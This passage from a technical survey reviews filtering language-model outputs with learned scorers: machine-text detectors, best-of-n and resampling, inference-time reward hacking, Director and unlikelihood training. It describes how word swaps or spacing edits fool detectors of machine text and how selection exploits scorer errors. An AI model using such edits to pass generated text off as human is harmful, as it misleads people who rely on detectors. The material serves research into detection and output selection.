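A highly accurate classifier may have learned what original writing is like, or only what one generator's writing is like. Bakhtin and colleagues investigated this by replacing words or swapping neighbouring ones in genuine Wikipedia passages. On average, the classifier scored the damaged passages as more original than the intact ones, although the generator correctly assigned them lower probabilities. The damage changed the classifier's score mainly near the ends of passages, where the generated text had been during training. The classifier also scored blocks of randomly generated text as more original than real text.

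Bakhtin and colleagues then searched for the word replacements that would change a score the most, using a passage about the English actor Robert Boulter. A higher score means more original, and scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The genuine continuation scored −0.25 and a generated one −0.77. Replacing five words raised the generated continuation to 0.00, well above the genuine text, even though this turned "After graduating with a degree in drama" into "After Health with a degree in edited". Five other replacements lowered the genuine continuation to −0.78. They describe such edits as changes to a few entities, meaning names of people, places and things, but several of the words in this example were ordinary ones.

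One edit made a true statement false by changing the Drum Theatre's location from "Plymouth" to "London". On its own, this change lowered the score from −0.25 to −0.47, more than any of the other four edits did. The density ratio offers a simpler explanation for the drop than fact-checking. A text's score falls when it becomes more probable under the model without becoming equally more probable in the corpus, and "London" made the passage more predictable to the generator, lowering its perplexity from 78 to 62. The predictable word would probably have lowered the score even if the theatre really had been in London.

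Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that their classifiers had learned the patterns of generated text rather than those of original writing. The loss treats the two classes symmetrically, so a classifier can succeed by modelling either one, and they argue that generated text is easier to model because its structure is much simpler. The scrambled passages and random blocks resembled neither class, so training had not determined how they would be scored. A classifier that recognises only its generator's patterns will rate any text without them as original.

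*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) supports this account with more recent evidence. It describes machine-written text as a compact core that a detector can learn, and human writing as too varied to model as a single class. It proposes training detectors to model only machine text and to treat whatever does not fit as human.

Bakhtin and colleagues reasonably defend their classifier by arguing that a filter only scores what the model writes, and the model almost never writes "After Health with a degree in edited". The language model excludes nonsense by giving it a low probability, so the classifier only has to correct the faults that remain. This defence works well for fluency, because generated text is often repetitive and readers dislike repetition. It works much less well for factual accuracy. Models do write fluent false sentences, and if a true sentence from the same model has the same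 patterns, a classifier that relies on those patterns cannot tell the two apart.

### The clues that detectors use

Dugan and colleagues studied which writing habits their detector relied on. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a larger network's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, and the researchers kept only the features whose activity these descriptions predicted well. They trained a simple classifier on the remaining features. It scored 96.8 on familiar data, compared with 98.0 for the full detector, so features that a person can understand account for nearly all of the detector's performance on that data. Dugan and colleagues describe these features as specific linguistic "tells" of machine-written text.

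The same study suggests that training on origin labels can make a network depend on peculiarities of its training data. The simple classifier scored 92.2 on the unfamiliar test set when it used features from the language model before detector training, while the full detector scored 75.2.

Some of the clues that a classifier can use to detect generated text are unrelated to language. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts used to test detectors. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation rate, without giving it the words themselves. Its F1 ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 out of 1. In two of the collections, every human-written abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. The human abstracts had kept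 the line breaks and spacing of their source files, whereas a model had produced the generated ones as a single block.

To test whether existing detectors use such clues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the spacing, line breaks and punctuation style of machine-written abstracts to match the human ones, without changing any words. One public detector had correctly identified fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts before the edit. The edit reversed between 42% and 58% of those correct verdicts, beyond the effect of a control edit that kept the machine style. Across all the machine-written abstracts, the detector's score for machine origin fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score of another detector, RADAR, which its developers had trained against a paraphrasing model, hardly changed.

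Baidu removed one clue of this sort when it deleted unfinished sentences from its negative examples. But if its web pages and novels also differed from ERNIE 3.0's output in spacing or punctuation, the classifier could have learned that difference instead. Its scores would then be of little use for choosing among the model's outputs, which all share the same formatting. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.34 out of 100 on one benchmark, but the features that mattered most differed markedly between benchmarks.

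### How sampling settings change the score

In the formula for the ideal score, p_model(x) is the probability that the system generates the text x, which depends on the sampling rule as well as the model. Each rule therefore has its own ideal classifier, and the same word can raise the score under one rule and lower it under another. Sampling from the full distribution produces too many improbable words, so an improbable word is evidence of machine origin. Top-k sampling never produces a word outside the k most probable ones, so a single such word proves that a text is original and should bring its score to 1.

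This reversal probably explains why the classifiers trained by Ippolito and colleagues sometimes did worse than guessing. The one trained on top-k text was right 90.1% of the time on top-k text but only 43.8% of the time on text sampled from the full distribution. The one trained on full-distribution text was right 81.7% of the time on that kind of text but only 47.8% of the time on top-k text. The one trained on top-p text, which lies between these extremes, was right between 78% and 81% of the time on all three kinds.

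People and classifiers also tended to make errors on different texts. Trained student raters were right about top-k text only 64% of the time, compared with 88% for the classifier. The gap was much smaller on top-p text, at 77% against 81%. One top-p passage described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. The raters recognised it as machine-written, which Ippolito and colleagues attribute to falsehoods and drifting topics, but the classifier labelled it human-written.

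Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida carried out a much larger comparison in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025). They used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 sampling settings. Besides temperature, top-k and top-p, these included repetition penalties, which make the model less likely to repeat words. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on some of these settings.

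| Trained on | Temperature below 1 | Temperature above 1 | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature below 1 | 95% | 63% | 68% |
| Temperature above 1 | 52% | 95% | 88% |
| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training on the mixture nearly eliminated the problem, with at least 95% accuracy in every setting. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human-written BBC articles in the test with news from other outlets, average accuracy dropped to 72%. They suspect that the classifier had overfitted to its human examples. It classified unfamiliar human writing as machine text, which seems to be the opposite of the error Bakhtin and colleagues found, where the classifier rated unfamiliar nonsense as original. Both results are compatible with the density ratio, which constrains scores only for the kinds of text that occur in training, so errors on other text can apparently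 occur in either direction.

Detectors that need no training can fail even more completely. Binoculars, one of the best known, measures how surprising a text is to a language model, relative to how surprising text in that context usually is, and classifies text with a low score as machine-written. Dubois and colleagues report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, as 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.02 at 1.1 and 0.002 at 1.3. Guessing would give 0.5, so at the two higher temperatures Binoculars ranked the human text as more machine-like in almost every pair.

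In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain how such a reversal happens. Human writers occasionally choose words to which a language model assigns very low probability, so the probability fluctuates strongly from word to word in human text. Sampling with a low temperature or restrictive top-k and top-p settings suppresses those words, so the probability fluctuates less in machine text. Raising the temperature or loosening top-k and top-p brings the unlikely words back and shrinks the difference. In their tests, the probability could fluctuate more in machine text than in human text at temperatures above about 1.2, and the detectors' rankings reversed.

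Other trained detectors have proved much less sensitive to temperature:

- *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) reports a detector trained at some temperatures between 0.01 and 1.0 and tested at others in that range. It did almost as well as when the temperatures matched.
- In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), a classifier trained on poems by GPT-4o went on to detect poems by the newer GPT-5.2. Its AUROC stayed between 0.956 and 0.981 at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2.
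- *Benchmarking the Detection of LLMs-Generated Modern Chinese Poetry* (2025) found a temperature of 1.5 the hardest for most detectors, but temperature had a negligible effect on the one that used RoBERTa, the same type of network that Dubois and colleagues trained.

Part of the disagreement comes from different sampling settings. The worst failures in Dubois and colleagues' study involve temperatures above 1 or repetition penalties, and *Learn-to-Distance* tested neither. The choice of generator probably matters too. At a temperature of 1.2, Llama-3.2-3B wrote largely nonsense, with a perplexity of about 7,000 compared with 14 for the human texts. Larger chat models such as GPT-5.2 tend to concentrate their probability on fewer words, so the same change in temperature alters their output less.

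The sampling settings used to generate a classifier's negative examples affect which outputs it scores highly as a filter. If a developer generates the negatives at a low temperature, the classifier learns to treat surprising words as a sign of original text. A wrong name or date can also be surprising, so if the system later samples at a higher temperature, the filter could give higher scores to outputs that contain mistakes. Developers can avoid this problem by generating the negatives with the settings the system will use, or with a mixture of settings.

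## Using the score to reject, re-rank or resample outputs

A program can use a trained classifier's scores to reject, re-rank or resample outputs without changing the language model.

1. Rejection: generate one continuation and score it. If the score is above the threshold, return the continuation. Otherwise discard it and try again, up to a set number of attempts.
2. Re-ranking, also known as best-of-n: generate n continuations, score them all and return the one with the highest score.
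3. Resampling: generate n continuations, score them all and draw one at random, with chances proportional to exp(s), where s is the score expressed as log-odds.

The weight exp(s) is the odds that the text is original, so a credibility score of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Suppose a model continues a passage about Mount Everest with one of four equally likely sentences. The scores below are invented so that a vivid but false sentence ranks highest. The last four columns show how often each sentence reaches the reader.

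| Continuation | Score | Weight | No filter | Rejection below 0.55 | Best of 16 | Resampling, large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its summit is 8,849 metres high, 8,849 metres high, 8,849 metres high. | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Climbers first reached its summit in 1953. | 0.50 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Its summit stands 8,849 metres above sea level. | 0.60 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 1% | 22% |
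| On a clear morning in 1935, two climbers became the first to stand on its summit. | 0.80 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 99% | 59% |

If the model generates the sentences in this order, rejection discards the first two, returns the third and never generates the fourth. Best-of-4 returns the fourth, and resampling returns it with 59% probability.

Over many requests, rejection keeps the accepted sentences in the proportions in which the model writes them. Best-of-n nearly always returns the same sentence, and a larger n reduces variety further. Resampling still returns all four sentences, in shares that approach fixed values as n grows. All three procedures make the loop rarer, which improves fluency. They also raise the share of the false sentence from 25% to between 50% and 99%, because they favor whatever the classifier scores highly.

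The number of attempts that rejection requires depends on the threshold. If one output in five passes, the model needs five attempts on average, but about 1% of requests will still have no accepted output after 20 attempts, so the developer needs a fallback. Re-ranking or resampling n candidates always requires n generations and n scorings, though a system can run them in parallel.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure that connects resampling with best-of-n. It weights each candidate by exp(λs), where the developer sets λ. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, at λ = 1 the procedure is the resampling described above, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. In the Everest example, λ = 2 would give the false sentence a share of 83%.

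### The limit set by the model

Even with a perfect classifier, none of these procedures can return a good answer that the model never generated. If the model writes the right answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a batch of 20 contains it only 2% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 misses it more than a third of the time.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this limit on mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had first answered wrongly. The model wrote ten new solutions to each, and at least one was correct for only 56.4% of the problems. A detector that estimates the chance of an error at each token picked a correct solution for 31.8%, compared with 25.8% for taking the most common answer. Errors are a more suitable target than origin, but the detector still often picked a wrong solution when a correct one was among the ten.

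Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that an imperfect score makes rare good answers even harder to obtain. For any selection method there are cases in which the chosen answer falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the average squared error of the score on the model's outputs, and C grows as the target answers become rarer. If there is a single target answer and the model writes it 1% of the time, C is 100. If ε² is also 0.01, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, though a particular classifier may do better.

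### The residual energy-based model

Holtzman and colleagues' 2018 work on cooperative discriminators was an important forerunner of these filters. They trained four scorers, for repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice, and added their scores to the language model's own log probability to guide the text during generation. They had found that scoring only the finished candidates worked poorly, because their search for probable text produced candidates too similar for re-ranking to help much.

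On hotel reviews, with only the repetition scorer active, raters preferred the system's output in 50% of comparisons and the plain language model's in 27%. None of the other three scorers improved overall quality on its own. The raters also compared the texts for repetition, contradiction, relevance and clarity, but not for factual accuracy. Their preferences are also an uncertain guide to quality. On passages from novels, they preferred the full system's continuation to the novelist's own by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this partly to the novelists' continuations being more surprising and referring back to earlier parts of the book.

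Bakhtin and colleagues carried out the fullest early test of resampling. They treated the language model and the classifier as one combined model:

P(x) = P_model(x) · exp(−E(x)) / Z

The energy E(x) is the classifier's negated log-odds, so exp(−E(x)) is the classifier's estimate of the density ratio. With an ideal classifier, the product would be the corpus distribution. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, of which there are about 10¹⁸⁸ with 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,096. Bakhtin and colleagues instead generated 10,000 continuations for each prefix, using top-k sampling with k = 10, and drew one with weights of exp(−E(x)).

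The combined model predicted unseen news text better than the language model did alone. Its estimated perplexity was about 12.4, compared with 14.9 for the language model and 13.9 for an ordinary language model with as many parameters as the combined model. To find out whether readers would notice the improvement, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three raters to choose the more reasonable of two continuations for each of 333 news article prefixes. The table shows how often they preferred the resampled continuation.

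| Classifier | Against the original language model | Against the larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reads left to right | 52.85% | 50.00% |
| Reads in both directions | 56.25% | 57.89% |
| Reads in both directions, larger, with extra training text | 58.93% | 59.89% |

The left-to-right classifier's results are consistent with chance. The other two classifiers produced real but modest gains, considering that each text was drawn from 10,000 candidates. In a separate comparison, raters preferred the human original to the best combined model's text 55.21% of the time.

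The choice of raters may have favoured the method. Bakhtin and colleagues tested applicants on telling real continuations from generated ones, the same task they trained the classifier on, and kept the better half, 26 people. This screening removes careless raters, but it also selects people who are good at recognising human-sounding text, and the researchers did not ask them to check facts.

One example shows how far the raters' preferences could diverge from accuracy. The prefix came from a report on an American football game between the Kansas City Chiefs and the Oakland Raiders. The larger language model continued it with broken sentences, including "they's been a factor". All three raters preferred the resampled continuation, which was smoother but moved on to the line-up of the Jaguars, a team that was not playing.

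Resampling also reduced repetition slightly, as measured by the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that occur only once in a text, though human text was still less repetitive. Most of the worst-scoring candidates contained repetition. One included "nuts like walnuts, walnuts and walnuts" in a list of foods that contain toxins. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that their method mainly makes the worst outputs less likely, which fits the small gains.

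A separate detector, trained on text from other generators, mistook 31.8% of the combined model's texts for human writing, compared with 17.8% for the language model alone. So the resampled text's resemblance to human writing was not specific to the classifier that selected it. But Bakhtin and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy, and all the improvements they report are in similarity to the corpus, repetition or raters' preferences.

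### RankGen

Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RankGen*, trained a scorer with 1.2 billion parameters to judge how well a continuation fits its prefix. The network turns the prefix and the continuation into two lists of numbers, p and c. The score is their dot product, p · c, which is high when the two lists point in similar directions. Training maximises the probability of the true continuation among a large set of alternatives:

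P(c | p) = exp(p · c) / Σ exp(p · c′)

The sum runs over the true continuation and about 3,000 negative examples. Half of the negatives are human-written passages from elsewhere in the same document, which are fluent and often on the same subject but do not follow from the prefix. The other half are continuations generated by an 11-billion-parameter language model. RankGen is therefore only partly an origin classifier, since it also learns to give low scores to human writing that does not follow from the prefix.

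Krishna and colleagues used MAUVE to compare methods. MAUVE is an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts matches a collection of human-written ones, and higher scores mean a closer match. They averaged the results over four language models and two sources of prefixes, Wikipedia and old books.

| Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Top-p sampling with p = 0.9, also known as nucleus sampling | 77.3 |
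| Best of 20 by the language model's own probability | 65.2 |
| Best of 20 by the number of words shared with the prefix | 79.7 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen | 83.4 |
| RankGen applied every 20 tokens, keeping the best two partial texts | 85.0 |

Re-ranking by counting shared words achieved more than a third of the gain from re-ranking with RankGen, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from staying on topic. Choosing the most probable candidate made the results worse, as expected, because searching for high-probability text produces repetition.

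Three versions of the scorer were trained only on books, with different negative examples. Using generated negatives alone gave a MAUVE score of 80.2, using passages from the same book alone gave 81.4, and using both gave 82.6. The version trained on generated negatives alone was far better at recognising generated text, scoring the original continuation above a generated one 91.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the version trained on same-book passages alone. So a scorer that is better at detecting a text's origin is not always better at choosing among generated texts.

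A filter only has to rank generated texts against each other. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes how a language model that grades other models' answers can fail at this. In its example, the best of four candidates has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice among them is random, and the expected quality is 0.74. The judge's agreement with the true quality across many different prompts can still look good.

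RankGen's better results took longer to produce. Generating a single sample took 0.8 seconds, generating and re-ranking 20 took 2.5 seconds, and the best-performing version took 5.9 seconds. Scoring took at most a tenth as long as generation.

Krishna and colleagues also hired English teachers and writers to compare 200 pairs of continuations, with three people judging each pair. The majority preferred RankGen's text to ordinary top-p text in 74.5% of pairs. The figure was 81% when the generator was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 68% when it was an 11-billion-parameter model. A stronger model may leave less for the scorer to correct, but results from only two generators are weak evidence of a trend.

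The writers explained each choice in one to three sentences, and Krishna and colleagues sorted the reasons for preferring RankGen into categories:

| Reason for preferring RankGen's text | Share |
|---|---|
| More relevant to the prefix | 37.7% |
| Better continuity or flow | 31.6% |
| Fewer errors of common sense | 8.0% |
| Does not contradict the prefix | 6.8% |
| Closer to the style of the prefix | 4.7% |
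| Less repetitive | 4.7% |
| More grammatical | 3.1% |
| Fewer contradictions within the continuation | 1.7% |
| More coherent, or other reasons | 1.7% |

None of the categories covers factual accuracy. The closest is common sense, which concerns whether a statement is plausible, not whether a particular name or date is right. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that RankGen's outputs "continue to be factually inaccurate at times", and some of the writers noticed such errors.

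A scorer that measures fit with the prefix can still remove a falsehood when the prefix contains the relevant fact. One prefix, from Wikipedia's article on the American Indian Movement, described a murder case and stated that a suspect was not indicted. The ordinary continuation said she was charged, and one writer rejected it because it contradicted the prefix. RankGen's continuation said she denied involvement, then described an FBI effort in early 2001 which the prefix did not mention. Neither published explanation addresses whether that description was true.

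### Choosing the extreme of many samples

Generating more candidates raises the chance that one of them is good, but also the chance of a large scoring error. The candidate with the highest score has often been scored too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n output either moves in one direction as n, the number of candidates, grows or changes direction exactly once. When quality rises and then falls, researchers call the decline reward hacking.

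Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the decline begins. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves with means μ_right and μ_wrong and standard deviations σ_right and σ_wrong. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The highest score among n answers is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln n), so the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one near

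n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4, the top right and top wrong scores are equal, at about 3.5, when n is about 23 (n*). By n = 10,000, the top wrong answer scores about 6.0 and the top right answer about 5.3, even though right answers score higher on average.

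Yano and colleagues tested this account on 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 answers from a language model. They scored the answers with reward models, networks that rate answers for quality, usually after training on human preferences. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They had a small Llama model write n answers per question, with n up to 512, and a reward model choose among them. They also tried subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. To compute the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on the Llama model's typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unfamiliar. Each cell gives the percentage of correct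 answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, orderly answer about quantities of laundry first out of 1,000, even though it gave 50 pounds instead of the correct 100. The model ranked a short, correct answer to a different question 976th. Adding the penalty moved the wrong answer to 996th and the correct one to first. Part of the improvement came from formatting, because the wrong answer had also ignored the instructions for presenting the result.

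These studies used reward models, so their figures do not carry over directly to origin classifiers. The risk may well be greater for an origin classifier used to improve accuracy, because its labels are a poor guide to truth. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that, with noise in 25% of the training labels, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates. If 95% of corpus statements and 70% of generated ones are true, treating origin labels as truth labels gets 5% of the corpus statements and 70% of the generated ones wrong, or 37.5% of a balanced training set. The comparison with the 25% figure is rough, because these errors are systematic and label noise is random.

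Large batches also weaken Bakhtin and colleagues' defence of their classifier. A few odd words could fool it, but they argued that the language model almost never writes such text. If one output in 5,000 contains text that fools the classifier, such text will appear in almost no batches of 20 but in 86% of batches of 10,000. Resampling offers only partial protection, because its weights grow exponentially with the classifier's log-odds. If the classifier wrongly gives one candidate log-odds of 12 and the other 9,999 log-odds of 0, resampling will pick the overrated candidate 94% of the time.

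Rejection has a related weakness on hard prompts. Suppose a threshold passes 80% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and the program keeps sampling until an answer passes. If half the model's answers are good, 94% of the accepted ones will be good. If only 1% are good, the figure falls to 14%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) finds the same problem when a system applies an acceptance threshold to the winner of best-of-n. For a given number of good candidates, adding more samples can only raise the chance of accepting a bad one.

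Several remedies rely less on the single highest score:

- Khalaf and colleagues lower λ so that the choice is less extreme. In a test where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses, this raised true quality by about 10% over best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards. Setting λ well requires a sample of outputs whose true quality is known, which for factual accuracy means checking facts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same approach only modestly helpful for robot-control models.
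- Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, repeatedly draw subsets of the candidates, find the winner in each and return the answer that wins most often. This beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 set-ups, but it needs short final answers that a program can count.
- Yano and colleagues estimate n* from the scores alone and stop generating when they reach it. This improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-n had been getting worse.
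- Huang and colleagues use a form of rejection sampling that limits how far the selected answers can drift from the model's usual output, and they proved that its performance does not decline as n grows.

The last of these remedies, like the penalty that Yu and colleagues tested, favours answers that are typical of the model. An origin classifier tends to give such text lower scores, which helps when the model's typical output is repetitive. On the reasoning questions, however, choosing the most typical answers gave better accuracy than following the reward model, so filtering out typical output could discard correct answers along with repetitive ones.

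## Repetition and self-contradiction: classifiers trained on labelled faults

An origin classifier tends to give a model's typical wording a low score even when nothing is wrong with it. Developers can avoid this by training the classifier on examples of a specific fault, such as a repeated phrase or a contradiction. Such classifiers reduce repetition a great deal and contradiction somewhat less, but they can leave false statements in place and sometimes introduce new ones.

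### From "generated" to a named fault

Suppose a model writes ten sentences and the tenth repeats the ninth. Origin labels make all ten negative examples, so the classifier has to learn which of their differences from the corpus matter. Fault labels mark only the tenth. The ideal score is then more useful because it is the probability that a text is free of the fault, provided that the fault is as common in the training examples as in the texts the classifier will score.

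Sound and faulty examples can also come from the same model. Spacing, punctuation and frequently used words are then much the same in both classes, so the classifier cannot use them as shortcuts. However, the examples then have to be labelled. A short program can find repeated phrases, but people usually have to read the text to find contradictions.

### Unlikelihood training

Developers can also use fault labels without a classifier, by training the language model itself to avoid the fault. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the corpus. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens:

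loss = −log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − α Σ log(1 − P(c | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

The sum is over the unwanted tokens c, and α is the weight of the penalty. With α = 1, an unwanted token adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if its probability is 0.1. The token-level version penalizes every token that has already occurred in the passage, except the correct next token. In the sequence-level version, the model generates a continuation, and the penalty applies to every token in it that belongs to a repeated phrase.

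Welleck and colleagues measured the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that were duplicates when the model always chose the most probable word. The share was 44.2% after ordinary training, 28.3% after token-level training and 5.8% after both kinds, compared with 0.6% in human text. In a separate comparison, both models' continuations were generated by searching for highly probable text, and raters chose the more natural of two. They preferred the continuation from the model given both kinds of training to the ordinary model's 82% of the time.

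In one published example, the models continue a passage about a basketball player. The ordinary model repeatedly wrote that he was named to the same college team, giving different dates. The retrained model wrote that he joined the All-NBA First Team in February 2012 and became a finalist for the Naismith Award in March. This version is less repetitive but almost certainly false, because All-NBA teams are made up of professionals and the Naismith Award goes to college players.

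### Steering each token

A classifier can also act while the model is writing. Instead of judging finished texts, it adjusts the probability of every possible next token. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment:

P(next token | no fault) ∝ P(next token) × P(no fault | text so far and that token)

Screening every candidate token with an ordinary classifier is slow because the classifier has to process each one separately. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 50,000 passes for every token written. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) reduced this to two passes by using a small language model that can write either with or without a chosen trait. Comparing the small model's two sets of probabilities shows how strongly each candidate token indicates the trait. Steering a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters this way took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without steering.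 An earlier method that adjusted GPT-2's internal activity at each step took 3.116 seconds per token. Krause and colleagues used GeDi to control sentiment, topic and toxic language, not repetition or contradiction.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, combined the generator and the classifier in one network. Director processes the text once and passes the result to two output layers, called heads. The language-model head gives the usual probability for each possible next token. For each of the same tokens, the classifier head gives the probability that the text is still free of the fault if that token comes next. Training alternates between ordinary text and labelled examples, and minimises a joint loss:

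L = L_language model + γ × L_classifier

Both terms are cross-entropy losses, and γ sets the weight of the classifier's. To generate text, Director multiplies the outputs of the two heads:

P(xₜ) = P_language model(xₜ) × P_classifier(no fault)^γ / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers can choose a different γ for generation than for training, and γ = 0 turns the steering off.

Suppose Director has written "Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and China. Its summit lies between Nepal and", and the language-model head gives "China" a probability of 70%, "Tibet" 20% and "India" 10%. Choosing "China" would repeat the phrase "Nepal and China", so the classifier head gives it 0.1 and the other two 0.9. With γ = 1, the final probabilities are 21% for "China", 53% for "Tibet" and 26% for "India". The classifier has made the repetition much less likely, but it has also raised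 the probability of the false ending, "India", from 10% to 26%.

### Director's results on repetition

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 to write the next sentence of a text. The model always chose the most probable token. They used it to generate training examples, then used a program to label each token by whether it belonged to a repeated sequence. The repetition score in the table combines repeats of one to five tokens, including phrases copied from the prefix, and gives longer repeats more weight.

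| Method | Repetition score | Average length in tokens | Word overlap with the human text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74.75 | 50.8 | 0.117 |
| Token-level unlikelihood training | 32.08 | 37.2 | 0.114 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood training | 16.30 | 29.7 | 0.119 |
| Director, labels for three-word repeats | 25.33 | 32.3 | 0.112 |
| Director, labels for repeats of up to four words | 20.50 | 30.3 | 0.115 |
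| GPT-2 with a rule against three-word repeats | 20.99 | 44.2 | 0.115 |

Director greatly reduced repetition, though sequence-level unlikelihood training reduced it further. Part of Director's gain came from writing shorter texts, which have less room for repetition. When Arora and colleagues made it write 52 tokens each time, its repetition score was 35.95, still less than half of GPT-2's. A fixed rule did about as well as the classifier, which is unsurprising because a program can define repetition exactly.

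None of these measures covers truth. In one published example, the models were given the headline "Canadian woman survives 3 days stranded in car on Iowa mud road" as a prefix. GPT-2 repeated the headline over and over, so its text agreed with the source. Director wrote a fluent sentence that contradicted the headline on both the place and the outcome, saying that the woman had been trapped on a Canadian highway and had died.

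### Human labels for contradiction

For contradiction, Arora and colleagues used DECODE, a data set that Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) introduced in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. Annotators received part of a conversation and continued it so that the last remark contradicted something the same speaker had said earlier. They wrote 17,713 such conversations. Nie and colleagues set aside 4,121 for validation and testing after three more annotators agreed that each contained a contradiction. The consistent examples came from existing conversations.

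This difference in origin gave classifiers a shortcut, because the annotators had written the contradictory endings on request. Nie and colleagues tested for it by deleting the earlier remarks that an ending contradicted, which made the conversation consistent. A classifier that read the whole conversation at once was right in 34.4% of these cases. It had apparently learned what a deliberately contradictory remark sounds like. Another classifier, which compared the last remark with each of the speaker's earlier remarks and used the highest contradiction score, was right 78.4% of the time.

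The pairwise design was also more reliable on real chatbot text. In test sets where half the conversations contained a contradiction, it correctly classified 93.2% of the conversations written by annotators and 84.7% of those between people and chatbots. Contradictions were much rarer in the full chatbot logs, at 381 of 8,933 utterances. The detector found 74% of these, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictions. A filter using this detector would therefore discard about three consistent replies for each contradictory one.

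Nie and colleagues then used the detector to re-rank replies from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, in logged conversations with people. They chose test cases in which half of BlenderBot's original replies were contradictory, so the rates are higher than in everyday use. With top-k sampling, re-ranking reduced the share of replies that the detector flagged from 29.0% to 1.1%. The share that human judges found contradictory fell much less, from 31.8% to 25.6%, and the detector had missed nearly all the contradictions that remained. Choosing among 20 samples by BlenderBot's own probabilities, without the detector, also lowered the share that human judges found contradictory, to 29.0%.

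### Director's results on contradiction

Arora and colleagues compared several methods on a BlenderBot model with 400 million parameters. One of them, FUDGE, uses a separate classifier to re-rank the ten most probable tokens at each step. Another, PACER, steers the model token by token and also re-ranks the finished replies.

| Method | Replies judged free of contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|
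| BlenderBot | 77.0% | 0.195 |
| Re-ranking | 87.0% | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 88.0% | 7.347 |
| PACER | 91.5% | 7.561 |
| Director | 92.1% | 0.190 |
| Director with an extra loss term | 94.2% | 0.238 |

A labelled text contains only one next token at each position, so the classifier head's outputs for all the other tokens receive no label. The extra loss term pulls those outputs towards 0.5.

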